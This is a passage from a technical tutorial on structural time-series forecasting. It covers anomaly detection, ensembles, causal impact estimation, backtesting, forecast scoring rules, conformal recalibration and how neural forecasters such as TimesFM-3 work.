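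the same as for slope shocks with variance $\sigma_\delta^2 = 2r\lambda^2$ in a local linear trend. So the variance of Prophet's forecast also grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, which means that at long horizons its intervals widen with about the power 1.5. Their width also depends strongly on the prior for the slope changes. A tight prior makes the past trend smoother, lowers $\lambda$ and thereby narrows the forecast interval, whether or not the future is more predictable.

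By default, Prophet estimates its coefficients by optimization, so its intervals cover future changepoints and noise but not uncertainty about the seasonal pattern. Full sampling adds that uncertainty but removes much of Prophet's speed advantage. The defaults suit a company that has thousands of daily series with strong weekly and yearly patterns but no analyst to look at each one. A structural model fits more closely than Prophet when a series has a wandering level.

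### Filling gaps and detecting anomalies

Structural models are often used for more than forecasting. TensorFlow Probability has a function that estimates missing values and another that infers the frequency of an irregular series and places the series on a regular grid. Both rely on the filter being able to skip missing observations.

Estimates inside a gap are usually more precise than a forecast of the same length because they also use the data after the gap. Suppose a sensor fails, leaving 24 hours between the last reading before the gap and the first one after it, and the level follows a random walk whose variance grows by $\tau^2$ per hour. If the level were known exactly at both ends, its variance in the middle of the gap would be $6\tau^2$, compared with $12\tau^2$ for a forecast 12 hours ahead.

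If another program will use the completed series, the analyst should give it several simulated paths. A single path of averages is smoother than real data, so estimates of daily peaks or volatility from it would be too low.

Detecting anomalies uses the filter's one-step forecasts. TensorFlow Probability can return these for every date in a series. The program divides each forecast error by its standard deviation,

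$$z_t = v_t/\sqrt{F_t},$$

and flags observations for which $|z_t|$ exceeds a threshold. The model then compares a reading with what is normal for that hour and season, so 6 GW of electricity demand could be unremarkable on a hot afternoon and alarming at 3 a.m.

The threshold has to reflect the number of readings. If errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 3 standard deviations produces false alarms on 0.27% of readings. That is about 24 a year for one hourly series, but about 65 a day for 1,000 series. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces this to about 1.5 a day. Real errors usually have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so setting the threshold from the model's own past errors is safer.

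If the program updates the model with a faulty reading that set off an alarm, that reading can cause a second one. With a gain of 0.5, a reading that is 10 units too high raises the estimated level by 5, so the next correct reading looks 5 units too low. Treating the flagged reading as missing avoids this. If the level has changed permanently, the program then ignores new readings until the forecast variance has grown enough for them to fall within the normal range. Accepting a new level after several similar readings in a row is faster.

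Faults in the training data can hide later ones, because the model attributes them to large shocks or high noise and its intervals become too wide to detect another fault. Modeling the noise with a heavy-tailed distribution reduces the problem, as does refitting the model without the readings that an operator has confirmed as faulty.

### One forecast among several

In 2017, Google's system for forecasting large numbers of daily series averaged many different forecasts. According to Scott, a specially configured version of bsts was a "powerful member" of this ensemble. The system was meant to save analysts' time, and averaging helped because nobody had to choose the right model for each series. Scott gives no figures for how much bsts contributed.

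The benefit of averaging depends on how similar the members' errors are. If $m$ forecasts have errors with the same variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $r$ between each pair, the variance of the average forecast's error is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

Averaging ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 gives an error 20% smaller than any one forecast's. Averaging infinitely many would reduce it by only 23%.

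Adding a different kind of model to an average of forecasts can improve it even if that model is less accurate on its own. Suppose one forecast has an error of 1.0, another has an error of 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their plain average has an error of 0.95. A structural model is a useful addition to a group of regressions or neural networks if its errors differ from theirs, for example because it adapts to a new level more quickly than they do.

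Combining whole distributions takes more care. If the program pools simulated paths from all the models, the variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their mean forecasts. The interval widens when the models disagree, which is often sensible. But if each model's interval has the right width, the pooled interval will be too wide, because the average forecast is more accurate than the individual forecasts.

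### Many series at once

A retailer with 1,000 products can fit a separate model to each, use the same parameters for all of them or choose something in between. TensorFlow Probability supports the first two options directly. For the first, the user defines a batch of models with separate parameters for each series and fits them in parallel. For the second, the user passes several series to one model, which treats them as independent examples of the same process. Each series then has its own states, but all share the variances.

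Sharing can greatly reduce the uncertainty about those variances. With three years of monthly data, the standard error of $\tau^2$ was about 0.09 for a true value of 0.1. With 100 such series, it would be about 0.009 if they all had the same variance. If bread sales are stable and ice cream sales are volatile, a common value makes the intervals too wide for bread and too narrow for ice cream.

A hierarchical model avoids having to choose between these extremes. It gives each series $i$ its own value and assumes that the values come from a common distribution, such as

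$$\log\tau_i \sim N(m_\tau,\,\omega^2).$$

The model estimates the average $m_\tau$ and the spread $\omega$ from all the series. If $\omega$ is 0.3, the standard deviations of the level shocks typically differ by about 30%. In that case, three years of data give $\log\tau_i$ a standard error of about 0.45, so the estimate puts about 30% of the weight on the series' own data and 70% on the group. After twenty years, the standard error is about 0.15 and the series' own data get 80% of the weight. The estimate for a new product therefore depends mostly on older products at first, and gradually more on its own data.

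dynestyx supports this with a plate, an instruction that repeats part of a model for each series, and Waxman and colleagues designed it to work with every filter and sampler in the library. In Stan or PyMC, the user can write the common distribution directly.

None of these arrangements makes the forecasts move together, because each series still receives its own shocks. If the forecasts for 100 stores each have a standard deviation of 10, the total has a standard deviation of 100 if the errors are independent, but 456 if the errors of every two stores have a correlation of 0.2. A company that planned its total stock from the independent forecasts would then greatly underestimate the uncertainty in total demand.

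To capture correlation between series, the model must include shocks or states that affect several of them. In the simplest case, bsts accepts several observations for the same date and gives them a common trend, while regression variables describe the differences between them. The R package *mbsts* (2020) fits correlated series together, each with its own trend, season, cycle and selected predictors. If the program simulates all the stores jointly, it can add the paths to get regional and national forecasts. These totals automatically agree with the store forecasts. Separate models for each region would not guarantee that agreement.

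### Estimating the effect of an intervention

A structural model can also forecast what would have happened without some event, such as an advertising campaign. CausalImpact, the R package of Brodersen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses control series that help predict the target but that the campaign did not affect, such as sales in regions without the campaign.
2. The program fits a structural model to the target before the campaign, with the control series as predictors and a spike-and-slab prior to select among them.
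3. It forecasts the target for the campaign period, using the control series' actual values from that period.
4. It subtracts each simulated path from the observed sales. The differences are a sample from the posterior distribution of the effect, and adding them up along each path gives the total effect.

Parameter estimation excludes the target's values from the campaign period. The control series provide information about influences they share with the target, such as the weather or the economy, and the trend and seasonal components account for the rest.

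The result depends on the assumption that the campaign doesn't affect the controls. Suppose sales would have been 100 without the campaign and are 108 with it. If the advertisements also reach the control region and raise its sales by 5%, the program forecasts about 105 and reports an effect of 3 instead of 8. If the campaign instead draws customers away from the control region and lowers its sales by 2%, the reported effect is about 10. Neither error is detectable from the data, because the controls may track the target perfectly until the campaign starts.

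The method also assumes that people don't change their behavior in anticipation of the event, that the relation between the controls and the target stays the same, and that nothing else affects only the target. If a competitor closed its store during the campaign, the estimated effect of the campaign would include any resulting change in the target. Judging these assumptions requires knowledge of the business.

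A longer campaign doesn't necessarily give a more precise estimate of the average effect. In the local level model with noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1$ and level-shock variance $\tau^2 = 0.1$, the 95% interval for the average effect is about ±1.8 over 12 periods and ±2.7 over 48, because the noise averages out but the level has more time to drift. Good controls explain some of this drift and so reduce $\tau^2$. The interval also depends on the prior. CausalImpact's default guess for the size of the level shocks is 1% of the series' standard deviation, which implies that the level will drift by only about 7% of that standard deviation in 48 steps. With a guess of 10%, the drift would be about 69% and the interval would be wider.

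CausalPy provides the same kind of analysis in Python. It calculates the impact as observed minus predicted values and can sum it over time. Besides the basis-expansion model, it offers *StateSpaceTimeSeries*, which uses the PyMC components and by default has a level, a slope and twelve seasons. The choice between the two matters most for totals, because the basis-expansion model treats errors in different months as independent. If the correlation between errors in consecutive months is 0.9, the interval for a twelve-month total should be almost three times as wide as the reported one.

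### How well the method recovers a known effect

The true effect is unknown in real data, so researchers test these methods on simulated data. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) compares a structural model of the CausalImpact type with three forms of synthetic control. A synthetic control is an average of untreated units, weighted to resemble the treated unit before the intervention. The original version allows only positive weights that add up to one. Another version, GSynth, instead uses a regression with effects for states, years and their interactions.

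The simulations imitate Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Pickett and colleagues used relationships from survey data on part-time work to generate 100 years of artificial data for 50 states and Washington, DC. They raised the share of part-time workers in Alaska by about 1.7 percentage points from year 50 onward and measured how closely each method recovered this effect. They repeated this 1,000 times in each of eight scenarios, which differed in how much Alaska resembled the other states and in how the outcome was generated.

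The structural model had only 50 observations before the intervention and up to 713 candidate predictors: 14 series for each of the 51 places, minus the outcome itself. Using all of them always improved the model's fit before the intervention and, on average, brought the estimated effect closer to the truth. The root-mean-square error of the estimated effect tended to fall when the outcome followed a factor model, in which fixed characteristics of each state have changing effects, but it tended to rise by a smaller amount when the outcome depended on each state's current characteristics.

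That second result is surprising because the predictors included Alaska's own current characteristics, which determined the outcome. It probably occurred because there were so many candidates. Among 713 unrelated predictors, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.45 with the outcome over 50 years by chance. A spike-and-slab prior discards most such predictors, but with so few observations it can't reliably distinguish a chance correlation from a real relationship.

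The same problem makes the fit before the intervention a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimated effect. Pickett and colleagues ranked the simulated datasets by fit and by the error in the effect. The correlation between the two rankings was often near zero, and for the structural model it was sometimes negative, meaning that a closer fit went with a larger error. They also considered an analyst who tries nine versions of the methods and keeps the one with the best fit. This analyst most often chose the most accurate version, but the third most common choice was the least accurate.

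The study doesn't show that CausalImpact is unreliable in its usual setting, where an analyst has a handful of carefully chosen controls and perhaps a hundred or more observations. The simulated states shared slow trends but apparently no sudden common shocks, and tracking such shocks is one of the main benefits of control series. Pickett and colleagues assessed the estimated effects but not the width of the intervals, so an estimate that was far off may still have had an interval wide enough to show the uncertainty. Their results still give good reason to choose controls from knowledge of the subject, keep the list short and distrust a nearly perfect fit.

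A better check is to pretend the intervention happened earlier. The analyst fits the model to the data before a false date, forecasts up to the real one and looks for an effect where none should exist. An estimate far from zero means the model would have found an effect even without a campaign. Leaving out one control series at a time shows whether the result depends on a single region. With a long enough record, the analyst can repeat the test at many false dates and count how often the 95% interval contains the true values.

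## Checking the forecasts and finding the fault

The check with false intervention dates is one use of backtesting, which compares forecasts made from past dates with what then happened. Repeating this from many dates shows how accurate the model is and whether its intervals are the right width. The pattern in the errors often suggests which component is at fault.

### Forecasting from past dates

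Suppose a company has 240 months of sales and needs forecasts up to twelve months ahead. A reasonable test has four steps:

1. Hold out the last 48 months.
2. Fit the model to the first 192 months and forecast the next twelve.
3. Add one month of data, refit or update the model and forecast again, stopping when a forecast reaches the end of the record.
4. Score the forecasts separately for each horizon, and score a seasonal naive rule on the same dates.

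This gives 37 starting dates, called forecast origins, and 444 forecasts. A single origin could fall just before a break or an unusually quiet year. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) points out that several origins cover different seasons, levels and trends. *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting library, says each test period should be as long as the horizon the company will use.

The number of forecasts overstates the evidence, because the 48 months contain only four separate years. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) forecasts 30 days ahead for 38 houses from 48 weekly origins, which makes 54,720 forecasts per model. The test period is 359 days, so it contains only eleven full, non-overlapping 30-day windows. Every origin falls on a Sunday, so the next-day scores cover only Mondays. Spacing the origins eight days apart would have avoided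 this.

Refitting at 37 origins can take a long time with MCMC. A cheaper option is to keep the parameter draws from the first origin and run the Kalman filter over the new months, which updates only the state. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, propose something in between. They keep the old draws but weight each one by how well it predicted the observations that arrived after the last fit, at times $i^*+1$ to $i$:

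$$w(\theta) \propto \prod_{j=i^*+1}^{i} p(y_j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\theta).$$

In a Gaussian structural model, the filter already computes these factors. As months pass, a few draws come to hold most of the weight. The method tracks this with a diagnostic for the largest weights and refits the model when it passes a threshold, such as 0.7.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that information from the future can easily leak into such a test. The search queries for unemployment claims are an example. To prevent leaks, the analyst has to repeat, at each origin, every step that uses data, including choosing predictors and scaling default priors. Economic figures should be the versions available at the time, and weather values should be forecasts. An analyst who compares ten specifications on the same dates should also hold back a final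 stretch of data, because the best score will be partly luck.

The seasonal naive rule predicts that next May will equal last May. This comparison is necessary because some series can't be forecast much better than a simple rule does. Hewamalage and colleagues note that for a pure random walk, no method can truly beat the last observed value. They also criticize studies that test a new method on seasonal data against a nonseasonal rule, which is too easy to beat. For a series that rises every year, like carbon dioxide, a fairer rule adds the latest yearly increase.

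A naive rule can produce intervals with accurate coverage, so accurate coverage alone does not justify a more complicated model. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. The simplest method took the latest wind speed and spread the 19 most recent errors around it. Its 90% intervals contained 89.2% of 5,136 outcomes.

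### Why a good fit proves little

Plots of fitted components look convincing partly because the smoother uses the same data it is fitting. In the three-observation example, the smoothed levels miss the observations by 1.4 on average, while the one-step forecasts miss by 2.3. With a large enough level variance and almost no observation noise, the fitted level would pass through every point, but the forecast would still just repeat the last value.

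Leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one observation and predicts it from the rest, has a milder version of this problem. When predicting a month in the middle of the series, the model can use the months on both sides. In the local level model with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.1$, the prediction variance is then about 1.19, compared with 1.37 for a forecast one month ahead. Bürkner and colleagues therefore leave out everything after the forecast origin.

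Even a genuine one-step test is weak evidence about longer horizons. A wrong slope barely affects next month's forecast but can ruin next year's.

### What the scores measure

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. The width of an interval from $L$ to $U$ is $U-L$. The interval score, or Winkler score, starts from the width of a $100(1-\alpha)\%$ interval. If the outcome misses the interval, the score adds a penalty, which is the gap between the outcome and the nearer end, multiplied by $2/\alpha$.

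The pinball loss judges a single quantile. If $u_p$ is the forecast of the quantile at probability $p$, the loss is

$$p\,(y-u_p)\ \text{ if } y \ge u_p, \qquad (1-p)\,(u_p-y)\ \text{ if } y<u_p.$$

If a shop loses nine times as much on each unit it is short as on each unit left unsold, it should stock the 90% quantile of forecast demand. The pinball loss at $p=0.9$ is then proportional to the money the shop loses.

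The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. Let $C(z)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to $z$, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(C(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz = E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'| .$$

The second form is convenient for MCMC output because a program only needs average distances between simulated values. The CRPS has the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) also relates it to the pinball loss, which converges to the CRPS, apart from a factor of 2, when averaged over an ever finer grid of quantiles.

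The log score is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the forecast density at the outcome $y$. To calculate it from MCMC draws, the program should average the densities before taking the logarithm. For all these scores except coverage, lower is better.

MASE judges only the point forecast:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute forecast error}}{\frac{1}{n-S}\sum_{t=S+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-S}|}.$$

MASE divides the forecast's average absolute error by the seasonal naive rule's average absolute error on the training data, so analysts can average it over series in different units. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so the point forecast should be the median of the simulated values.

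The second step of the earlier filter example shows how the scores work. The forecast was normal with mean 11 and variance 2, and the outcome was 13. The 80% interval is $11 \pm 1.28\sqrt2$, or 9.19 to 12.81, so it just misses. For a normal forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) gives a closed form for the CRPS. With the sign set so that lower is better, it is

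$$\text{CRPS} = s\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\phi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-m}{s},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. Here $s$ and $z$ are both 1.414, so the score is $1.414 \times (1.192+0.294-0.564) = 1.30$.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 80% interval | Do the intervals contain the outcome as often as they should? | Miss |
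| Width, 80% interval | How precise is the forecast? | 3.62 |
| Interval score, 80% interval | Is the interval narrow without missing badly? | 5.50 |
| Pinball loss, 90% quantile | Is this quantile in the right place? | 0.17 |
| CRPS | How close is the whole distribution to the outcome? | 1.30 |
| Log score | How much density did the forecast give to the outcome? | 2.27 |
| MASE | How large is the error compared with a naive rule's past error? | 0.8, if the naive error was 2.5 |

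A single score is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because individual scores would vary widely even if the forecast distribution were correct. The CRPS would then average $s/\sqrt\pi = 0.80$. A forecast with the same mean and twice the standard deviation would have scored 1.20 here, slightly better, because the outcome was unusually far from the mean. But it would average 0.93 over many outcomes with a true variance of 2.

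Checking coverage alone doesn't reveal that a forecast is too wide if the extra width comes from ignoring information. Gneiting and colleagues compared four forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed every time. The ideal forecaster knew each mean. The "climatological" one knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes and always issued it. The "unfocused" one mixed the right distribution with a shifted copy. The fourth, named after the meteorologist Hamill, always issued a wrong forecast, chosen at random to be too high, too low or too wide.

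| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All four have nearly perfect coverage, but the climatological intervals are 41% wider than the ideal ones. A retailer who used the full range of last decade's sales as the forecast for every month would likewise get good coverage from unnecessarily wide intervals. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply.

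Estimating coverage also requires many outcomes. With 37 independent forecasts, the observed coverage of a calibrated 80% interval has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so observed coverage of 70% would not be very surprising. Overlapping forecasts make this standard error larger.

The CRPS and the log score differ most on extreme outcomes. An outcome five standard deviations from the mean has a log score 12.5 higher than one at the mean, enough to dominate an average over dozens of forecasts. Its CRPS is about 4.4 standard deviations. The log score is better if rare misses have serious consequences, and the CRPS is better if a few faulty readings shouldn't determine the result. For yes-or-no events, the log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. In an example from the documentation of the R package scoringutils, overconfident probabilities raised the average score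 by 0.072 and underconfident ones by 0.047.

MASE is less reliable on short records. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated data from a seasonal ARIMA process and found that the denominator varied by about 33% from series to series with 24 months of data, compared with 9% with 200 months. A MASE above 1 also doesn't prove that the model did worse than the naive rule, because the denominator comes from the training period, which may have been calmer than the test period. Comparing the model's MASE with the naive rule's MASE on the test dates shows which was more accurate.

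To decide whether one model forecasts better than another, the analyst subtracts their scores at each origin. The Diebold–Mariano test then divides the average difference by its standard error. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calls this test the standard for comparing two methods. If the CRPS differs by 0.05 on average over 37 origins, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.049 even before allowing for overlap, so the difference isn't enough to prefer either model.

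All of these scores evaluate the forecast one date at a time, so they don't detect a wrong correlation between months. A company that cares about annual sales should add up the months in each simulated path and score the forecast of the annual total.

### Reading the errors

Sampler convergence is worth checking before looking for a fault in the model. After that, the most useful diagnostic is the one-step forecast errors, each divided by its forecast standard deviation. If the model is right, these scaled errors are independent and roughly standard normal.

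Checking the one-step forecast errors starts with a plot of their autocorrelation. With 240 independent errors, about 95% of sample correlations fall within ±0.13. A positive correlation between neighboring errors usually means that the level adapts too slowly, so the forecasts miss in the same direction for several months in a row. If the correct steady gain is 0.5 and the model uses 0.1, the correlation is 0.63. If the correct gain is 0.1 and the model uses 0.5, the correlation is −0.24, because the level overreacts and then has to reverse. In monthly data, a correlation at a lag of twelve suggests a problem with the seasonal component.

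Forecast errors that grow with the level of the series suggest taking logarithms, and errors that are large in some seasons or periods call for a noise variance that changes. A few isolated errors beyond four standard deviations suggest outliers, while a run of errors in one direction after a large one suggests a break. The smoother helps to distinguish outliers from breaks afterward, because it estimates how much of an error was observation noise and how much was a shock to the level.

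The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the shape of the whole forecast distribution. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values below the outcome, or in practice the share of simulated values below it. In the scored example it is 0.92. Over many correct forecasts, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat:

- A U shape means that outcomes land in the tails too often, so the distributions are too narrow. If the forecast standard deviation is half what it should be, 52% of the values fall in the outer two tenths instead of 20%.
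- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide.
- A slope means bias. If most values are near 1, the forecasts are too low.

For small counts, many simulated values tie with the outcome, so the program should draw the PIT value at random from the range that the tie covers. A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good, since all four forecasters that Gneiting and colleagues compared produced one. Each horizon needs its own histogram. For forecasts several steps ahead, neighboring PIT values are correlated even when the model is right.

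Cumulative error plots show when one model predicts better than another. The bsts package draws them with a single function, which Scott uses to compare models of unemployment claims. A steadily growing gap between two curves means the better model has a general advantage. If the gap appears over three months and then stays constant, the advantage comes from one event and may not recur. The function uses parameters estimated from the full record, so it is safer to plot errors from forecasts made using only the data available at the time.

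### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals widen too fast with the horizon | Slope shocks are too large, often because of a loose prior | Use a semilocal trend or a tighter prior on the slope shocks |
| Intervals are too narrow for months after a shock | The model has constant variances, but the shock began a volatile period | Let the noise variance change over time, or recalibrate on recent errors |
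| Errors repeat each cycle | The seasonal pattern has changed, has too few wave pairs, or should be multiplicative | Let the season evolve, add wave pairs or take logarithms |
| A regression effect vanishes out of sample | Chance correlation, or predictor values that came too late for a real forecast | Select predictors again at every origin, shorten the list, and use only values available at the time |
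| One level break widens all later intervals | The model explains the break with a larger variance in every month | Add a break term or give the level shocks heavier tails |
| Forecasts for counts go below zero | Normal noise | Use a Poisson or other count model |

The same symptom can have more than one cause, so the analyst should change one component at a time and repeat the test from the same forecast origins. When errors repeat, a good first step is to average them by calendar month. If the forecast for every December is too low by about the same number of units, the seasonal pattern has changed. If the shortfall grows with sales, modeling the logarithm of sales is the better remedy.

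Forecasters sometimes replace negative values in count forecasts with zero, as *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* does with its quantiles. When the outcome can't be negative, this can lower the pinball loss and never raises it. But setting negative draws to zero biases totals upward. If each day's forecast is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the adjustment raises the daily mean to 1.40, so the mean monthly total from the adjusted paths is 40% higher.

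### When every model is wrong

Averaging over parameters and models accounts for uncertainty about which candidate is right, but not for the possibility that all of them are wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with two candidate models that give an event a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If the true probability is 0.5, the two are equally wrong, and a sensible method would give them similar weight. But 55 occurrences in 100 trials make the 0.8 model about a million times as probable as the 0.2 model. The chance of a result at least that lopsided in either direction is 37%.

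Oelrich, Ding and colleagues found the same behavior in a well-known model of seven economic time series (*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, 2020). Among nine versions of the model, one had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled blocks of the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the samples, one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different versions did so at least once. They show that overconfidence is most likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, or understate the variation in the data. Overconfidence should be less of a problem in a spike-and-slab regression, because its candidate subsets of predictors overlap heavily.

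More data doesn't generally fix a misspecified model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the posterior then narrows around the parameter values that bring the model closest to the truth, as measured by expected log score. The posterior's intervals for those values no longer have their stated coverage. One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1. With $w = 0.5$, each observation counts half as much, so the posterior is wider. But a single $w$ can't in general correct the uncertainty of all parameters at once. This repair also barely changes the width of a forecast when that width comes mostly from future noise.

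Past forecasts are the only real check here, because they compare the model with the world instead of with other models.

### Heavier tails, break terms and recalibration

Replacing normal observation noise with Student's $t$ reduces the influence of outliers. With $\nu$ degrees of freedom, an observation $z$ scale units from its expected value gets the weight $(\nu+1)/(\nu+z^2)$. For $\nu=4$, the weight is 1 at one unit and 0.17 at five. This assumes that extreme readings are isolated and temporary. If the level has really moved, the model will underweight the first observations at the new level and adapt late. Jewson also cites work on linear regression in which the tails of Student's $t$ were still too light to remove the influence of outliers completely.

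An explicit break term is a predictor that is 0 before a certain date and 1 afterward, like the seat belt term in Durbin's model. Using one assumes that the analyst knows the date and that the change is a lasting shift. The term can make forecast intervals much narrower. In a 240-month series with $\sigma^2=1$, $\tau^2=0.1$ and one added jump of 10 units, omitting the term raises the estimated $\tau^2$ to about 0.52 and widens the twelve-month interval from ±3.1 to ±5.4. Including it returns the interval to roughly its earlier width.

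A break term suits an event that won't recur, such as a change in how an agency defines unemployment. If a jump of this size happens about once in twenty years, the larger variance estimated without a break term is correct on average, although a normal distribution spreads the risk over all months instead of concentrating it in one. For a series that breaks now and then, heavy-tailed level shocks describe the risk more accurately.

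Conformal recalibration leaves the forecasts unchanged and sets the intervals from their past errors. In the basic version, the analyst collects $m$ absolute errors for one horizon, sorts them, and uses the one at position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the half-width. With 37 errors, a 90% interval uses the 35th smallest. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. To preserve the model's month-to-month differences in width, the analyst can divide each error by the model's forecast standard deviation before sorting, then multiply the selected value by the standard deviation of the new forecast.

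The guarantee behind this method requires exchangeable errors, meaning that their order carries no information. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, the paper for an R package, point out that serial dependence and changing conditions violate this. Adaptive versions adjust the target after every outcome:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\alpha - v_t),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. For a 90% interval and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which usually widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Long-run coverage is then correct for one-step forecasts even if conditions change, but nobody has proved the same for this rule at longer horizons. It also promises nothing about any particular month.

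Wang and Girolimetto tested five variants on electricity prices in New South Wales in April 2026, 15 to 60 minutes ahead. Overall coverage of the 90% intervals was between 88.9% and 90.5%, but it drifted noticeably over stretches of 100 intervals. The narrowest intervals were on average 47.2 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour wide, compared with 53.0 for the basic method. The basic method still had the better (lower) interval score, 89.1 against 90.2, because it was penalized less for misses.

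Each horizon needs its own calibration. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that the size and bias of errors differ substantially between horizons, particularly after conditions change. Calibration also adjusts slowly at long horizons, because the error of a twelve-month forecast can't be measured until a year after the forecast is made. After a shock, one-month intervals can adjust within a few months, while twelve-month intervals are still calibrated on forecasts made before it.

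Recalibrated intervals don't come with simulated paths that the analyst could add up to get an interval for annual sales. The analyst can instead recalibrate the interval for the annual total directly, using past errors in annual forecasts, but the 48 held-out months contain only four non-overlapping years. With four errors, an 80% interval depends entirely on the largest one.

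## How neural forecasters differ, and how the two are combined

The remedies so far keep the structural model and change a component, a prior or an interval. A neural forecaster instead learns from many series how to forecast, while a structural model estimates a few parameters from one series. The carbon dioxide model has four unknown variances, and the analyst chooses its trend and season in advance. Google's TimesFM-3, introduced in August 2026 (Jain and Sen, 2026), has 330 million weights, none of which represents a level, a slope or a month.

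### One set of weights for many series

To train a neural forecaster, a program computes a forecast from a stretch of a series and scores it against the values that followed. It then changes all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this for millions of stretches from many series. The weights are fixed after training, so forecasting a new series takes a single calculation on its past values, with no parameters to estimate. This works to the extent that the new series behaves like some of the training series.

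Neural forecasters differ in what they output. DeepAR, which Amazon researchers introduced in 2017, uses a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers forward and updates it at every time step. DeepAR maps a series' history to the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the next value, with weights trained by maximum likelihood (*VAEneu*, 2024). To forecast a year of monthly data, the program draws a value for the first month, feeds it back in as if it were an observation, draws the second month, and so on. This produces a joint path, as in a structural model, but a thousand paths take 12,000 network steps.

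MQ-RNN, from the same period, outputs chosen quantiles for all future steps at once, so it needs neither the normal distribution nor the feedback. According to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), each network of that generation worked only for the dataset it was trained on and had to be retrained for a different set of covariates (explanatory variables).

Time-series foundation models removed that restriction. In February 2024, *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Sen and Zhou, 2024) presented the first TimesFM, which was pretrained on 100 billion time points and could forecast series from new datasets directly. It was trained to minimize squared error, which rewards only a good central forecast. Most current models, including Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai 2.0, minimize the pinball loss instead (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). This lets the network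 learn each quantile without assuming any shape for the distribution.

### TimesFM-3 step by step

Suppose the model gets 240 months of carbon dioxide readings and has to forecast the next twelve.

1. The program rescales the series, so that parts per million and billions of dollars look alike to the network. If the trend is strong, it also subtracts a straight line.
2. It cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values. The 240 months fill seven and a half patches, so the program pads the first one. A small network turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers, called a token.
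3. It adds placeholder tokens for the future.
4. The tokens pass through 20 transformer layers. Each layer updates a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. Some layers combine patches of the same series, using only the present and the past. Others combine different series at the same date.
5. The last layer gives nine quantiles for every future month, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten. The program converts these 108 numbers back to parts per million.

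Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and used it as input for the next, so errors could build up. TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole horizon in one pass.

The network's input does not indicate that the data are monthly. Each patch covers two years and eight months, so January's position shifts from one patch to the next, and the network has to infer the yearly cycle from the values alone.

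The quantiles reflect how much the continuations of similar histories varied during training. Unlike the formula $P + h\tau^2 + \sigma^2$ for the local level model, they don't separate uncertainty about the present level from future noise, so if an interval looks too wide, the analyst has no separate variances to examine. The network can also return a 60% quantile below its 50% quantile, though sorting the nine values fixes the order. Ebrahim and colleagues found such crossings in 32% to 46% of forecast steps on simulated demand with many zeros, but almost none on other kinds of series.

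### What nine quantiles leave out

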